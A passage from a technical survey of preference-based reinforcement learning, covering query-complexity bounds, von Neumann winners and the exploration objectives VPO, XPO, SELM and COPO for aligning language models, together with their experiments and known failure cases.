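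Step 3 maximises a norm over pairs of policies, and Efroni and colleagues had no efficient algorithm for this kind of problem. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the maximisation with a random draw. They assume that the reward is a sum over steps and that some standard method can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. Each round, their algorithm draws reward weights from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, trains a policy on the resulting reward, and has a person compare one of its trajectories with one from the previous round's policy.

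Their regret bound is of order √(κd³T). It grows faster with d than κd√T does, but more slowly with κ, and is smaller whenever κ exceeds d.

Waiting for a person after every round is impractical, so a second version of the algorithm collects unlabelled trajectory pairs until the determinant of the design matrix grows by a set factor. People can then label the batch in parallel, and the number of batches grows only as d log T. Within a batch, the algorithm picks the pairs that increase the determinant most and may skip the rest. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with computer-generated preferences, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues found that both versions did about as well as training on the true reward. Choosing pairs this way greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. However, this was a single easy task, and in the worst case any algorithm with regret of order √T needs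 a number of comparisons proportional to T.

### The preference-to-reward interface

A robot can run millions of episodes in a simulator, but human answers are expensive. Wang and colleagues therefore count the two separately: sample complexity is the number of episodes, and query complexity is the number of comparisons people make. Their preference-to-reward interface sits between a person and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, and the interface returns a number, as follows:

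1. At the start, every reward function in the class ℛ is a candidate, and the record of labelled trajectories is empty.
2. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory τ_0 as the permanent opponent.
3. When a request for τ arrives, check whether the interface has already answered it. If so, return the same number.
4. Otherwise compute r(τ) − r(τ_0) for every candidate r. If the highest and lowest values differ by less than 2ε_0, return any one of them.
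5. If they differ by more, have people compare τ with τ_0 m times, and let ō be the share of comparisons that τ wins. Return r̂, the permitted reward difference for which σ(r̂) is closest to ō.
6. Add τ and r̂ to the record, and drop every candidate whose squared errors on the record add up to more than ε_0²/4.

For example, if τ wins 73% of the comparisons, the interface returns 1. The returned rewards are relative to the reward of τ_0. This shifts them all by the same constant, so it does not change which policy is best.

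The returned numbers are slightly wrong, so the learning algorithm has to tolerate errors. Let g(ε) be the largest error in every reward at which it still finds an ε-optimal policy, and set ε_0 = g(ε)/2. For problems with finitely many states and actions, g(ε) is about ε/(4H). Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm then needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards, and that people make at most of order

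κ²·d_E²/g(ε)²

comparisons, up to logarithms. Here d_E is the eluder dimension of the reward class after adding an unknown constant to each function.

The number of episodes does not appear in this formula because of steps 4 and 6. People see a trajectory only if two candidates disagree about it by at least 2ε_0, so at least one of them is wrong by ε_0 or more. Yet both candidates fit all the trajectories that people judged earlier. Each trajectory shown to people is therefore a surprise in the sense of the eluder dimension, and there can be at most d_E of them. Each requires m comparisons, where m is of order κ²·d_E/ε_0². After that, the candidates agree closely enough on every trajectory that the algorithm can run for any number of further episodes without another human label.

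This is most useful when the environment is complicated and the reward is simple. A robot whose reward has ten features may need a huge number of episodes to learn how clothes fall, but d_E is still about ten times a logarithmic factor.

The upper bound on comparisons does not grow with the number of episodes, but it can still be larger than that number. In one of the paper's examples, people compare single actions instead of trajectories. With ten states, four actions and 50 steps, the upper bounds are 5 million/ε² episodes and 4 million·κ²/ε² comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the logistic function κ is at least 4, so the bound on comparisons is at least about 13 times the bound on episodes. The lower bound on comparisons also still applies to the interface. An average shortfall of 1/√T requires ε of about 1/√T, which makes 1/ε² about T, so the upper bound on comparisons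 then grows in proportion to T.

### What a fixed opponent costs

The largest factor in the query bound is κ², where κ is 1 divided by the link function's smallest slope. For trajectory rewards that span a range of 10, that slope is about 0.000045, so κ² is about 485 million.

The number m in step 5 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. By that formula, finding the reward of a single trajectory to within one half, with 95% confidence, takes 29 billion comparisons. This is far more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for labels that vary as much as a coin flip, while a trajectory with a lead of 10 wins almost every time, so its labels hardly vary. A calculation that uses their actual variance gives about 340,000 comparisons, a number proportional to κ rather than κ². The bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues for finding an ε-optimal policy, of order κd³/ε² comparisons, is also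 proportional to κ.

Even 340,000 comparisons for one trajectory is far too many, and the number is this high partly because the trajectory is compared with τ_0. The random policy that produced τ_0 probably left the clothes in a heap. As the robot improves, people prefer its piles to the heap almost every time, so the labels no longer distinguish a good pile from a slightly better one. Comparing the trajectory with one whose reward differed by only 1 would give the same precision after about 80 comparisons.

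*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) also compares against a fixed opponent, but that opponent is a reference policy that generates a new trajectory each episode. This has the same weakness if the reference policy is poor. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) updates the opponent at intervals to remove the exponential scaling for language models, as a later section explains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the slope can shrink exponentially with the episode length, and conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the global minimum.

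Another problem with step 5 is that it assumes m answers to the same question are independent. Someone who has just preferred the neat pile to the heap will give the same answer again. Wang and colleagues discuss a variant in which people rank many trajectories at once, including copies of the same two, and think one person is unlikely to rank the copies independently. Asking a different person each time would help, provided they all share the same true reward.

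Because the interface treats the learning algorithm as a black box, it also uses more comparisons than necessary. When rewards belong to whole trajectories, its query bound grows as the cube of the eluder dimension. Wang and colleagues reduce this to a linear dependence by building the comparisons into an optimistic algorithm. Each round, that algorithm chooses the policy, the plausible reward and the plausible environment that maximise

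E[r(τ)] − r(τ_0),

then runs the policy and has a person compare the result with τ_0. Without the subtraction of r(τ_0), the algorithm could raise its optimistic value simply by picking a reward function that is high everywhere. The price of the better dependence is that people answer a question every round, so the number of comparisons now also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

Chen, Jia and colleagues similarly adapt their algorithm for learning from totals by replacing the loss for fitting totals with one for fitting comparisons. They obtain a sample-complexity guarantee of the same form.

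### Why a pair is not just a longer trajectory

An apparent shortcut turns comparisons into ratings by treating the two robots as a single robot with two bodies. Its state is a pair of states, its action is a pair of actions, and its reward is r⋆(τ_1) − r⋆(τ_2). The answer "the first one is better" is then a good rating for the pair, so any algorithm for good-or-bad labels can run unchanged.

Kausik and colleagues prove that this always fails if the aim is low regret for both policies. The value of a pair is V(π¹) − V(π²), which is highest when π¹ is the best policy and π² is the worst. An algorithm that learns well on the combined problem therefore learns to pair a perfectly folded pile with the worst heap it can make. Its regret over both policies grows in proportion to T, at about half the gap between the best and worst policies per round. This holds for every rating algorithm whose own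 regret grows more slowly than T, and for every problem in which some policies are better than others.

The first policy of each pair becomes nearly optimal, so the shortcut can still produce one good policy at the end. The result does not contradict the guarantee for the preference-to-reward interface, which is also a black-box method, because Wang and colleagues measure only the policy the learning algorithm returns. The regret for pairs would also count the poor trajectory τ_0 in every comparison.

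The repaired reduction uses the inside of the rating algorithm, namely its confidence set, and leaves aside its rule for choosing policies. In each round it

1. uses the comparisons to find all plausible combinations of environment and reward difference;
2. keeps the policies that are best under at least one of these combinations;
3. runs the two remaining policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, meaning that two plausible combinations disagree about it the most.

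This is the method of Dueling RL without the restriction to linear rewards. The regret is of order C_P + C_F, as for single ratings, but C_F now refers to differences between reward functions. Kausik and colleagues show that taking differences increases the eluder dimension by a factor of at most nine, with the scale ε halved, so with one label at the end of each episode the regret is of the same order as with ratings. The bound again leaves out the slope of the feedback curve, which increases regret more for comparisons than for ratings. The reduction also requires the same hard search over policies as Dueling RL, so it shows how many labels are enough but not how to compute the policies.

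### Preferences that no reward can represent

Suppose a third of the judges rank three ways of folding as A, B, C, another third as B, C, A, and the rest as C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but a randomly chosen judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability two thirds. To represent these preferences, a reward function would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A single person's preferences can also form a cycle, as the psychologist Amos Tversky found in experiments in 1969. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the decisive disadvantage of models that use a link function is that they assume there are no cycles.

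Without a reward there is no best policy in the usual sense. Let M(τ, τ′) be the probability that people prefer τ to τ′, with no restriction except that M(τ, τ′) + M(τ′, τ) = 1. A von Neumann winner is a policy π⋆ that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy:

E[M(τ, τ′)] ≥ ½ for every π′, with τ from π⋆ and τ′ from π′.

In the example, the winner picks A, B and C with probability one third each. Against A, it ties when it picks A, wins with probability one third when it picks B, and wins with probability two thirds when it picks C. Counting a tie as half a win, this averages to one half. Any single choice would lose to one of the others two thirds of the time.

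Such a policy always exists if policies may randomise. Suppose two players each choose a policy, and the player whose policy wins the comparison gets the point. This game is symmetric, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes that the symmetry guarantees such a policy.

An alternative is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the largest number of others. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives an example with five options in which the Copeland winner beats three of its four rivals, but the von Neumann winner never picks it and instead picks each of three other options with equal probability. A Copeland winner can lose to another option, and adding copies of an existing option can change which option wins.

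The von Neumann winner takes account of how often a policy wins but not by how much. When a reward exists and the environment is deterministic, the winner is still the policy with the highest reward. In a random environment, the winner can have a much lower average reward than another policy. Suppose a safe policy always earns 0, while a risky one earns 3 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The risky policy's average reward is −2.2, but under the Bradley-Terry model it wins 57% of comparisons with the safe one, so it is the von Neumann winner if these are the only two policies.

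To find a von Neumann winner, Wang and colleagues use optimistic maximum likelihood. The learner keeps every combination of environment and preference function M whose log-likelihood is close to the highest. In each round it

1. chooses a policy π_t and a plausible combination for which π_t has the highest win rate against its toughest opponent;
2. chooses the opponent, and a plausible combination, for which π_t has the lowest win rate;
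3. runs both policies, has a person compare the trajectories, and updates the set of combinations.

At the end it picks one of the policies π_1, …, π_T at random. The opponents serve only to generate informative comparisons.

In the example, a learner that overrates A will play A. If some surviving preference function has C beating A, the search for an opponent can find C. Enough comparisons between A and C then rule out every function in which A is unbeatable, and the learner must start mixing.

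The proof combines an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the win rate. A von Neumann winner wins at least half the time against any policy, so the optimistic win rate from step 1 is at least one half. The pessimistic win rate from step 2 is no higher than the true win rate of π_t against its toughest opponent. That true win rate therefore falls short of one half by at most the disagreement between two plausible combinations about the pair of policies the learner runs. Each new label reduces such disagreements. To ensure that no policy beats the final one more than ½ + ε/2 of the time, the learner needs on the order of d_M·log|ℳ|/ε² comparisons, where ℳ is the class of preference functions and d_M is its eluder dimension, plus a similar term for learning the environment.

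This bound does not contain κ because the goal is a win rate, so the learner never has to convert probabilities into rewards, the step where a flat link magnifies errors. However, the dimension d_M may be large because ℳ contains functions of two trajectories. Steps 1 and 2 also require a search over all policies, opponents and plausible combinations, for which no efficient method exists in general.

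A method that needs less computation works if people judge only the final state, as they might with a pile of clothes. Two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. The copy whose final state the person prefers gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Each copy's rewards keep changing because its opponent keeps learning, so the algorithm needs a regret guarantee that holds even when an adversary picks the rewards. Averaging one copy's policies over all rounds then gives an approximate von Neumann winner. With finitely many states and actions, the method is computationally efficient and needs on the order of |S|²|A|H³/ε² comparisons. For ten states, four actions, 50 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 5 billion comparisons, ignoring constants, to find a policy that no other beats more than 55% of the time. Language-model researchers study the same game with a KL penalty, which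 changes how fast a learner can find the winner.

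## Optimistic training objectives for language models

Optimism requires a measure of how uncertain each reward is, and nobody has a practical way to compute one for a large neural network. A design matrix over all of a language model's parameters is as infeasible as the matrix the natural gradient requires. The likelihood-based confidence set needs no matrix, but for every policy the learner would have to search the set for the most favourable reward network. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) say that confidence intervals for arbitrary neural networks are extremely difficult to construct, and give this as a key reason why earlier online methods for language models left out exploration.

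In one week of May 2024, three groups independently published nearly the same way to avoid the problem. Each method adds a single term to the language model's training loss to serve the same purpose as the confidence set.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

All three methods start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues built on the closed-form best policy. They substitute its rearranged form, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so β log Z cancels and leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

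L(π) = −Σ log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. Minimising L fits a reward and finds its best policy in one step. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implied reward.

Online DPO repeats this, and in each round the current policy writes two responses, a judge picks one, and the developer minimises L again over all the data. This is greedy sampling, and it can fail when the reference model seldom writes the better response. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for a problem with only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best policy. That is 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000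 at β = 0.01.

### Rewarding a high attainable value

Joint maximisation, described earlier, picks the reward in the confidence set whose best policy is worth the most. Let J⋆(r) be the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy can reach under the reward r, and let L(r) be the negative log-likelihood of the labels. The problem is then to maximise J⋆(r) subject to L(r) ≤ L_min + margin. A Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a price λ for each unit of misfit:

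J⋆(r) − λ[L(r) − L_min − margin].

Dividing by −λ, dropping the constants and writing α for 1/λ gives the objective of value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), the method of Cen and colleagues:

minimise L(r) − α · J⋆(r).

Any reward r̂ that minimises L(r) − αJ⋆(r) also has the highest J⋆ in a confidence set, the set of rewards whose loss is within L(r̂) − L_min of the minimum L_min. Every reward r in this set fits the labels at least as well as r̂, so L(r) ≤ L(r̂). Since r̂ is the minimiser, L(r̂) − αJ⋆(r̂) ≤ L(r) − αJ⋆(r) ≤ L(r̂) − αJ⋆(r), and therefore J⋆(r̂) ≥ J⋆(r).

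The converse can fail because J⋆ is a convex function of the reward, and maximising a convex function may leave some margins that correspond to no α. Cen and colleagues derive the link to a confidence set only for the opposite problem, in which a learner with a fixed dataset is pessimistic and adds αJ⋆ instead of subtracting it, which makes the objective convex. In the optimistic case, a developer who picks α by hand does not know how wide the corresponding confidence set is, or whether it contains the true reward.

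### The calibration policy

As it stands, the VPO objective has no minimum. Adding 100 to every reward leaves L(r) unchanged, because comparisons reveal only differences, but it raises J⋆(r) by 100. Wang and colleagues met the same difficulty and subtracted the reward of a fixed trajectory. Cen and colleagues use a calibration policy π_cal, a fixed distribution over responses, and set its average reward to zero. In their monograph, Chen and colleagues write this as a subtraction:

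J⋆(r; π_cal) = J⋆(r) − E[r(x, y)], with y from π_cal.

This is the most that any policy can gain over the calibration policy, after paying the KL penalty. It also has a simple formula. J⋆(r) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts, and the rearranged closed form gives, for every response y,

β log Z(x) − r(x, y) = −β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

Averaging over responses from π_cal turns the left side into J⋆(r; π_cal). Both the reward and the intractable sum Z(x) are then gone, and since π_ref does not change during training, VPO amounts to minimising

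L(π) + αβ · E[log π(y | x)], with y from π_cal.

The extra term lowers the probability of whatever the calibration policy tends to write, unless the labels support it.

Suppose a reference model writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, β = 1, and the reference model is also the calibration policy. B's reward can differ from A's by at most 3. If B is better by 3, the best policy gains 0.77 over the calibration policy. If B is worse by 3, the best policy gains only 0.20, by avoiding B. Before any labels arrive, VPO therefore sets B's reward 3 above A's, and its policy writes B 69% of the time.

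Now a judge prefers A. A reward model that favours B has a log-likelihood 3.0 lower than one that favours A, but at α = 10 the extra term adds 10 × (0.77 − 0.20) = 5.7 in B's favour, so the policy does not change. A second label for A widens the log-likelihood gap to 6.0, above 5.7, and the policy's probability of choosing B falls to 0.6%. DPO, with the same limits on the reward, would have reduced it to 0.6% after the first label.

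Cen and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the regret of VPO is at most of order

exp(2B + B/β) · √(qdT),

up to logarithms, where B bounds the length of the weight vector and q is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. The rate √T is the usual one. The exponential factor is 20 when B and β are both 1, but about 4 × 10^22 at β = 0.02, a value in the range developers use.

Chen and colleagues describe a refinement by Li and Yan that avoids this factor. Their method uses the latest policy as the calibration policy and draws the two responses from the last two policies. For a finite set of responses without prompts, the regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T for small β and T^(2/3) at β = 1. The next section covers the problem with a fixed calibration policy that motivated this change.

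### Exploratory preference optimisation

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, uses the reference model for calibration and estimates the average from responses that the algorithm has to collect anyway. In round t, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes another, ỹ_t. A judge compares them, and the new policy is the one that minimises

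L(π) + α · [log π(ỹ_1 | x_1) + … + log π(ỹ_t | x_t)].

Xie and colleagues describe this as a one-line change to the code of online DPO. Setting α to zero gives back the DPO loss.

They derive the extra term by starting from the policy. By the closed form, the best policy π⋆ satisfies r⋆(x, y) − β log[π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = V⋆(x) for every response, where V⋆(x) is the best attainable value for the prompt. For any other policy, the same expression gives the value that policy implies. The reward of ỹ_t is fixed, so raising the implied value requires lowering log π(ỹ_t | x_t).

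The same identity explains why one response in each pair comes from the reference model. Let g = β log(π/π_ref) − r⋆ be the error in a policy's implied reward. Then for any policy π,

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β · E_ref[log π − log π⋆] + E_π[g] − E_ref[g],

where E_ref averages over the reference model's responses and E_π over the policy's own. To check this, replace β log π⋆ with r⋆ − V⋆ + β log π_ref. Everything on the right cancels except the average of V⋆, which is J(π⋆), and E_π[g], which is −J(π). XPO's extra term keeps E_ref[log π] low. Comparisons between the two kinds of response reduce E_π[g] − E_ref[g], from which any constant in the reward drops out. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring, even when the reference model has good coverage.

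The derivation also works token by token, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. It does not work for the clothes-folding robot, because the probability of a trajectory depends on randomness in the environment as well as on the policy.

The guarantee needs the Bradley-Terry model, a class Π of policies that contains π⋆, and a bound V_max/β on how far log π can be from log π_ref. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy from T rounds then falls short by at most a constant times

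(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

Here C is the coverability from the earlier section, applied to whole responses, and it does not depend on the reference model. With two responses, C is at most 2 for every β, so XPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β that makes online DPO fail.

Other factors in the bound are still large. The factor exp(2R_max) grows with the range of the reward about as fast as κ² does. The bound also depends on the size of Π. If Π contains every possible setting of a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, log |Π| is about 9 × 10^10, and the bound is uninformative until there are more comparisons than that.

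### Counting similar responses

The third method from that week was self-exploring language models (SELM), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues. It also adds the best attainable value to the objective for fitting the reward, and Cen and colleagues interpret SELM, XPO and VPO as one method with different calibration policies. According to Xie and colleagues, SELM has no proven bound on the number of comparisons it needs, whereas VPO has one for linear rewards and XPO has one for general policy classes.

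None of the three extra terms depends on how often anyone has judged a similar response. Each uses only the model's own probabilities, and the data limit its effect through the likelihood. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration*, regard this as a weakness. Their method, count-based online preference optimisation (COPO), returns to an explicit bonus.

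They start with joint maximisation for linear rewards, which again adds a multiple of the design-matrix norm to a policy's estimated value, and prove regret of order κd√T. If every pair of prompt and response has its own feature, the norm becomes a matter of counting, and COPO maximises

−L(π) + α · E[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)], with y from π,

where N(x, y) is the number of times the pair has occurred and λ is a small constant.

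The average count bonus is generally larger than the norm, although Bai and colleagues state that the two are equal. For example, a policy that chooses evenly between two responses, each seen 100 times, has a norm of 0.07 and an average bonus of 0.10. The count version is still optimistic, but it explores policies whose value the data already determine well, as the trajectory bonuses did in an earlier example.

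A language model hardly ever writes the same long response twice, so almost all counts would be zero or one. COPO instead estimates the counts with a coin-flipping network, which Lobel and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each time a response occurs, the algorithm assigns it a new vector whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the vector from the response. For a response that has occurred m times, the best prediction is the average of its m vectors. The squared entries of this prediction average 1/m, and the bonus is the square root of that average. A response seen once gets a bonus of 1, and a response seen 100 times gets about 0.1.

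The input to this network is the language model's last hidden state, so responses that the model represents similarly share their counts. The network has only two hidden layers, of 32 and 20 units. Its output for a response unlike anything in the data depends on how it happens to extrapolate, but the bonus matters most for these responses.

### The experiments

In the main experiments on all four methods, a model supplied the new preference labels. VPO, SELM and COPO used PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, and XPO used a preference model with 8 billion. The standard test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model compares the trained model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The table gives the length-corrected win rate in per cent after three rounds. The baseline is DPO run for three rounds without the extra term.

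| Method | Starting model | Repeated DPO | With exploration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.19 | 22.15 | −0.04 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 22.19 | 24.25 | 2.06 |
| COPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.19 | 26.91 | 4.72 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.17 | 34.67 | 1.50 |
| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.17 | 35.54 | 2.37 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 27.33 | 29.35 | 2.02 |

Xie and colleagues caution that retraining a model with a different random seed can change the win rate by three to four percentage points. Only COPO's gain on Zephyr is clearly larger than that. The Zephyr rows are also not independent. Cen and colleagues took their DPO scores from the SELM experiments, and Bai and colleagues report the same scores, so one unlucky DPO run would make every method compared with it look better.

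Cen and colleagues emphasise VPO's best round rather than its last. They split about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, into four parts, used one for ordinary DPO and ran a round of VPO on each of the others. VPO scored 22.53 after its first round, two points above DPO at the same stage, but was slightly behind DPO after the second and third. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades two-turn conversations out of ten, VPO finished at 7.61 and DPO at 7.46.

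They also trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise posts, with a larger version as the judge. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's, but VPO won the direct comparison, by a larger margin with α = 0.1 than with α = 0.01. In a toy problem with ten responses, averaged over 50 runs, a suitable α gave slightly higher regret in the first 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run, as one would expect from exploration.

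XPO used 20,000 prompts per round. It was behind DPO after the first round and ahead after the second and third. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, it finished at 27.2, compared with 24.9 for DPO, and it also did better on school mathematics problems. The conference version of *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes its focus as purely theoretical and leaves the experiment out of the main text.

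In each round of COPO, the model wrote one new response per prompt, PairRM ranked it with the two responses from UltraFeedback, and training used the best and worst of the three. The final score on Llama was 33.8 with a bonus weight α of 0.01, 35.5 with 0.1 and 34.8 with 0.5, so this weight matters about as much as the choice of method. Without the correction for length, SELM had a higher win rate on Llama than COPO, at 34.8 against 32.9. On Zephyr, COPO's answers grew noticeably longer in the last round and its length-corrected win rate fell. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus favours long answers because these differ more from earlier ones.

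### What still has to be optimised

VPO and XPO do without a confidence set but still require a difficult search, because their guarantees assume that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. In the simplest case, log π is a linear score minus the logarithm of a normalising sum. The DPO loss is then convex in the weights, but XPO's extra term is concave, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β shrinks. The loss becomes convex once β is at least about R_max, but such a heavy penalty leaves little room to explore.

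COPO has the gradient problem described earlier, because a bonus hardly affects training if the model almost never generates the response that receives it. VPO and XPO instead lower the probability of common responses, but their extra term doesn't determine which other responses become more likely.

Part of this difficulty comes from the starting model rather than the algorithm. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separately count the reward queries the algorithm makes and the responses it samples from the model. They measure coverage by C_ref, the largest ratio of π⋆(y | x) to π_ref(y | x). If the best policy nearly always gives an answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts, C_ref is about a million.

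Good coverage is unnecessary for keeping the number of rewards small, as the bound for XPO shows. But Foster and colleagues prove that it is necessary for keeping computation small. For rewards with a range of 1 and d features, any algorithm in their framework must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C_ref}.

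In their construction, one hidden response has a high reward, and the reference model rarely writes it. The algorithm can sample from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about C_ref attempts. It can also change the model's weights to make the response likely, but this works only if the new weights point almost exactly in the right direction. When there are many features, a guess almost never does. An exploration bonus does not help, because the algorithm learns a response's features only by sampling it.

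Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation is polynomial in C_ref. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference model and requests rewards only for pairs whose feature difference the design matrix covers poorly, so more sampling improves coverage without requiring more rewards. It then alternates between fitting the reward and collecting new pairs. To write a response, it draws candidates from the reference model and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). It sets the estimated reward difference to zero for pairs that remain uncertain after the first phase, whereas a bonus would increase the estimate.

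With ten features, a reward range of 1, and β and the permitted shortfall both set to 0.1, SpannerSampling needs about 10,000 rewards and 10^10 · C_ref samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here C_ref is at most e^10, or about 22,000. The finished policy also takes a lot of compute to run, since each answer requires about C_ref draws from the reference model.

According to Foster and colleagues, this extra sampling is unavoidable in general. They prove that an algorithm that explores only with policies from the trained class, as XPO does, cannot both use few reward evaluations and run in polynomial time, even if the running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C_ref and exp(R_max/β).

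An algorithm may need less computation if it can explore one token at a time. If the best policy doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens in a response, C_ref for the whole response is 2^100, but the ratio for a single token is only 2. Foster and colleagues show that the computation required can depend on the single-token ratio, provided that the best policy has the same simple form at every token.

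## When optimism collects the wrong comparisons

Optimism steers the learner towards responses whose reward is uncertain. With good-or-bad labels this is enough, because trying a response yields a label for it. A comparison measures only the difference in reward between two responses, so the learner must also choose the right response to compare against. Li and Yan prove that VPO can choose the wrong one for an exponentially long time, and that the sampling rule of XPO and SELM has a similar weakness. Each proof uses an example with three responses and no prompt.

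### Two bad responses compared with each other

In the first example, response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have a true reward of 0. The reference model and the first policy both produce each response a third of the time. The calibration policy, whose average reward VPO uses as its zero point, produces A more than half the time, and B and C equally often. In every round, VPO draws both responses from the current policy.

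With probability 4/9, neither response in the first round is A. The label then compares only B and C, so A could have any reward, and VPO's bonus determines the estimate. The bonus favours reward models under which some policy gains a lot over the calibration policy. The calibration policy mostly writes A, so the possible gain is largest when A has the lowest permitted reward, 0, and the better of B and C has the highest, R_max. The next policy therefore writes A with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(R_max/β)). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about one in 22,000, so the next comparison is almost certainly between B and C again.

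VPO correctly treats the reward gap between A and the other two as uncertain, but it then generates more of B and C, and comparing these with each other never measures the gap. Tuning the bonus weight α does not help, because the labels do not constrain A's reward until A appears in a comparison, and until then even a tiny bonus determines that reward.

Li and Yan prove that if R_max/β is at least 3, then with probability at least 4/(9e), about 0.16, VPO falls short of the best policy by at least 1/2 in every round from the second up to round

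exp(R_max/β)/2.

The factor 4/9 is the chance that the first round misses A, and 1/e is a lower limit on the chance that all the later rounds miss it too. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the failure lasts about 11,000 rounds, and the shortfall is at least 0.93 per round. At β = 0.02, the failure lasts 2.6 × 10^21 rounds. So loose analysis does not fully explain the exponential factor in VPO's regret bound. The regret bound for greedy sampling in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) also contains an exponential factor, e^(2η), even though greedy sampling uses no bonus.

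In their monograph, Chen, Chi and colleagues rewrite VPO's extra term, apart from a constant, as −αβ · KL(π_cal ‖ π). This term pushes the policy away from the calibration policy, which in this example means away from the right answer. The proof requires a calibration policy that produces A more than half the time, so it does not apply if a developer calibrates against the uniform reference model itself.

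### A poor opponent

An obvious fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy. In the first example, this would soon produce comparisons between A and the other two. Li and Yan interpret XPO and SELM as versions of this scheme that use the reference model as the calibration policy.

The paper's second example shows how optimism can fail. Response A now has a reward of 0, B has R_max and C has R_max − 2. The reference model writes B and C with probability 1/W each and otherwise writes A. (The paper uses κ for W, but this report already uses κ for the curvature constant.) When W is large, the reference model seldom writes the responses people like.

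Let R_max = 10, W = 10,000 and β = 0.1. The current policy writes B or C, and the opposing response is nearly always A. B beats A 99.995% of the time and C beats A 99.97% of the time. If the policy writes B and C equally often, it loses a comparison about once in 5,000 rounds. As long as it has lost none, the optimistic fit gives both responses the maximum reward, and the policy keeps writing them equally often. The best policy would write B almost every time, and the current policy falls short of it by about 0.93 per round. Direct comparisons between B and C would soon show that B is better, because B wins 88% of them.

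The general result holds for β up to 1 and W up to exp(R_max/β). With probability at least 1/64, the shortfall is at least 0.01 in every round from the second up to the smaller of W and exp(R_max)/2. The constants are weak, but the number of rounds is again exponential. This failure requires a wide range of rewards, whereas VPO's failure in the first example needs only a small β. When R_max = 1, for instance, exp(R_max)/2 is only 1.4, so the result covers no rounds.

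### Moving the calibration policy

Li and Yan's remedy is to update the calibration policy every round. After round t, their algorithm fits the reward that minimises

L(r) − α_t · J⋆(r; π_t),

where π_t is the policy it has just run. The bonus now favours responses that might beat the current policy by a wide margin, and the next policy π_{t+1} writes them. The algorithm then compares a response from π_t with one from π_{t+1}, which measures the gap that made those responses attractive.

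Suppose the current policy in the first example writes only B and C. The possible gain over that policy is largest if A has a high reward, so the next policy writes A and the judge compares it with B or C. In the second example, if a policy writes both B and C, the judge soon compares them with each other.

The regret bound avoids the exponential factor because the algorithm does not need to measure large reward gaps precisely. Suppose a poor response has lost N comparisons with a better one. Its chance of winning is probably no more than about 1/N, so its reward is at least log N lower. The closed form of the best policy then implies that the policy generates the poor response about w · N^(−1/β) times as often as the better one, where w is the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. Over T rounds, this allows about T · w · N^(−1/β) further comparisons of the pair, so N cannot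 grow much beyond (wT)^(β/(β+1)). With w = 1 and a million rounds, this limit is 1,000 comparisons at β = 1 and about four at β = 0.1.

The full proof must also allow for the bonus, whose weight α_t grows as t^(1/(β+2)). A heavier bonus makes the fitted reward less faithful to the labels, while a lighter one weakens the guarantee of optimism. Balancing the two gives regret of order

W^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

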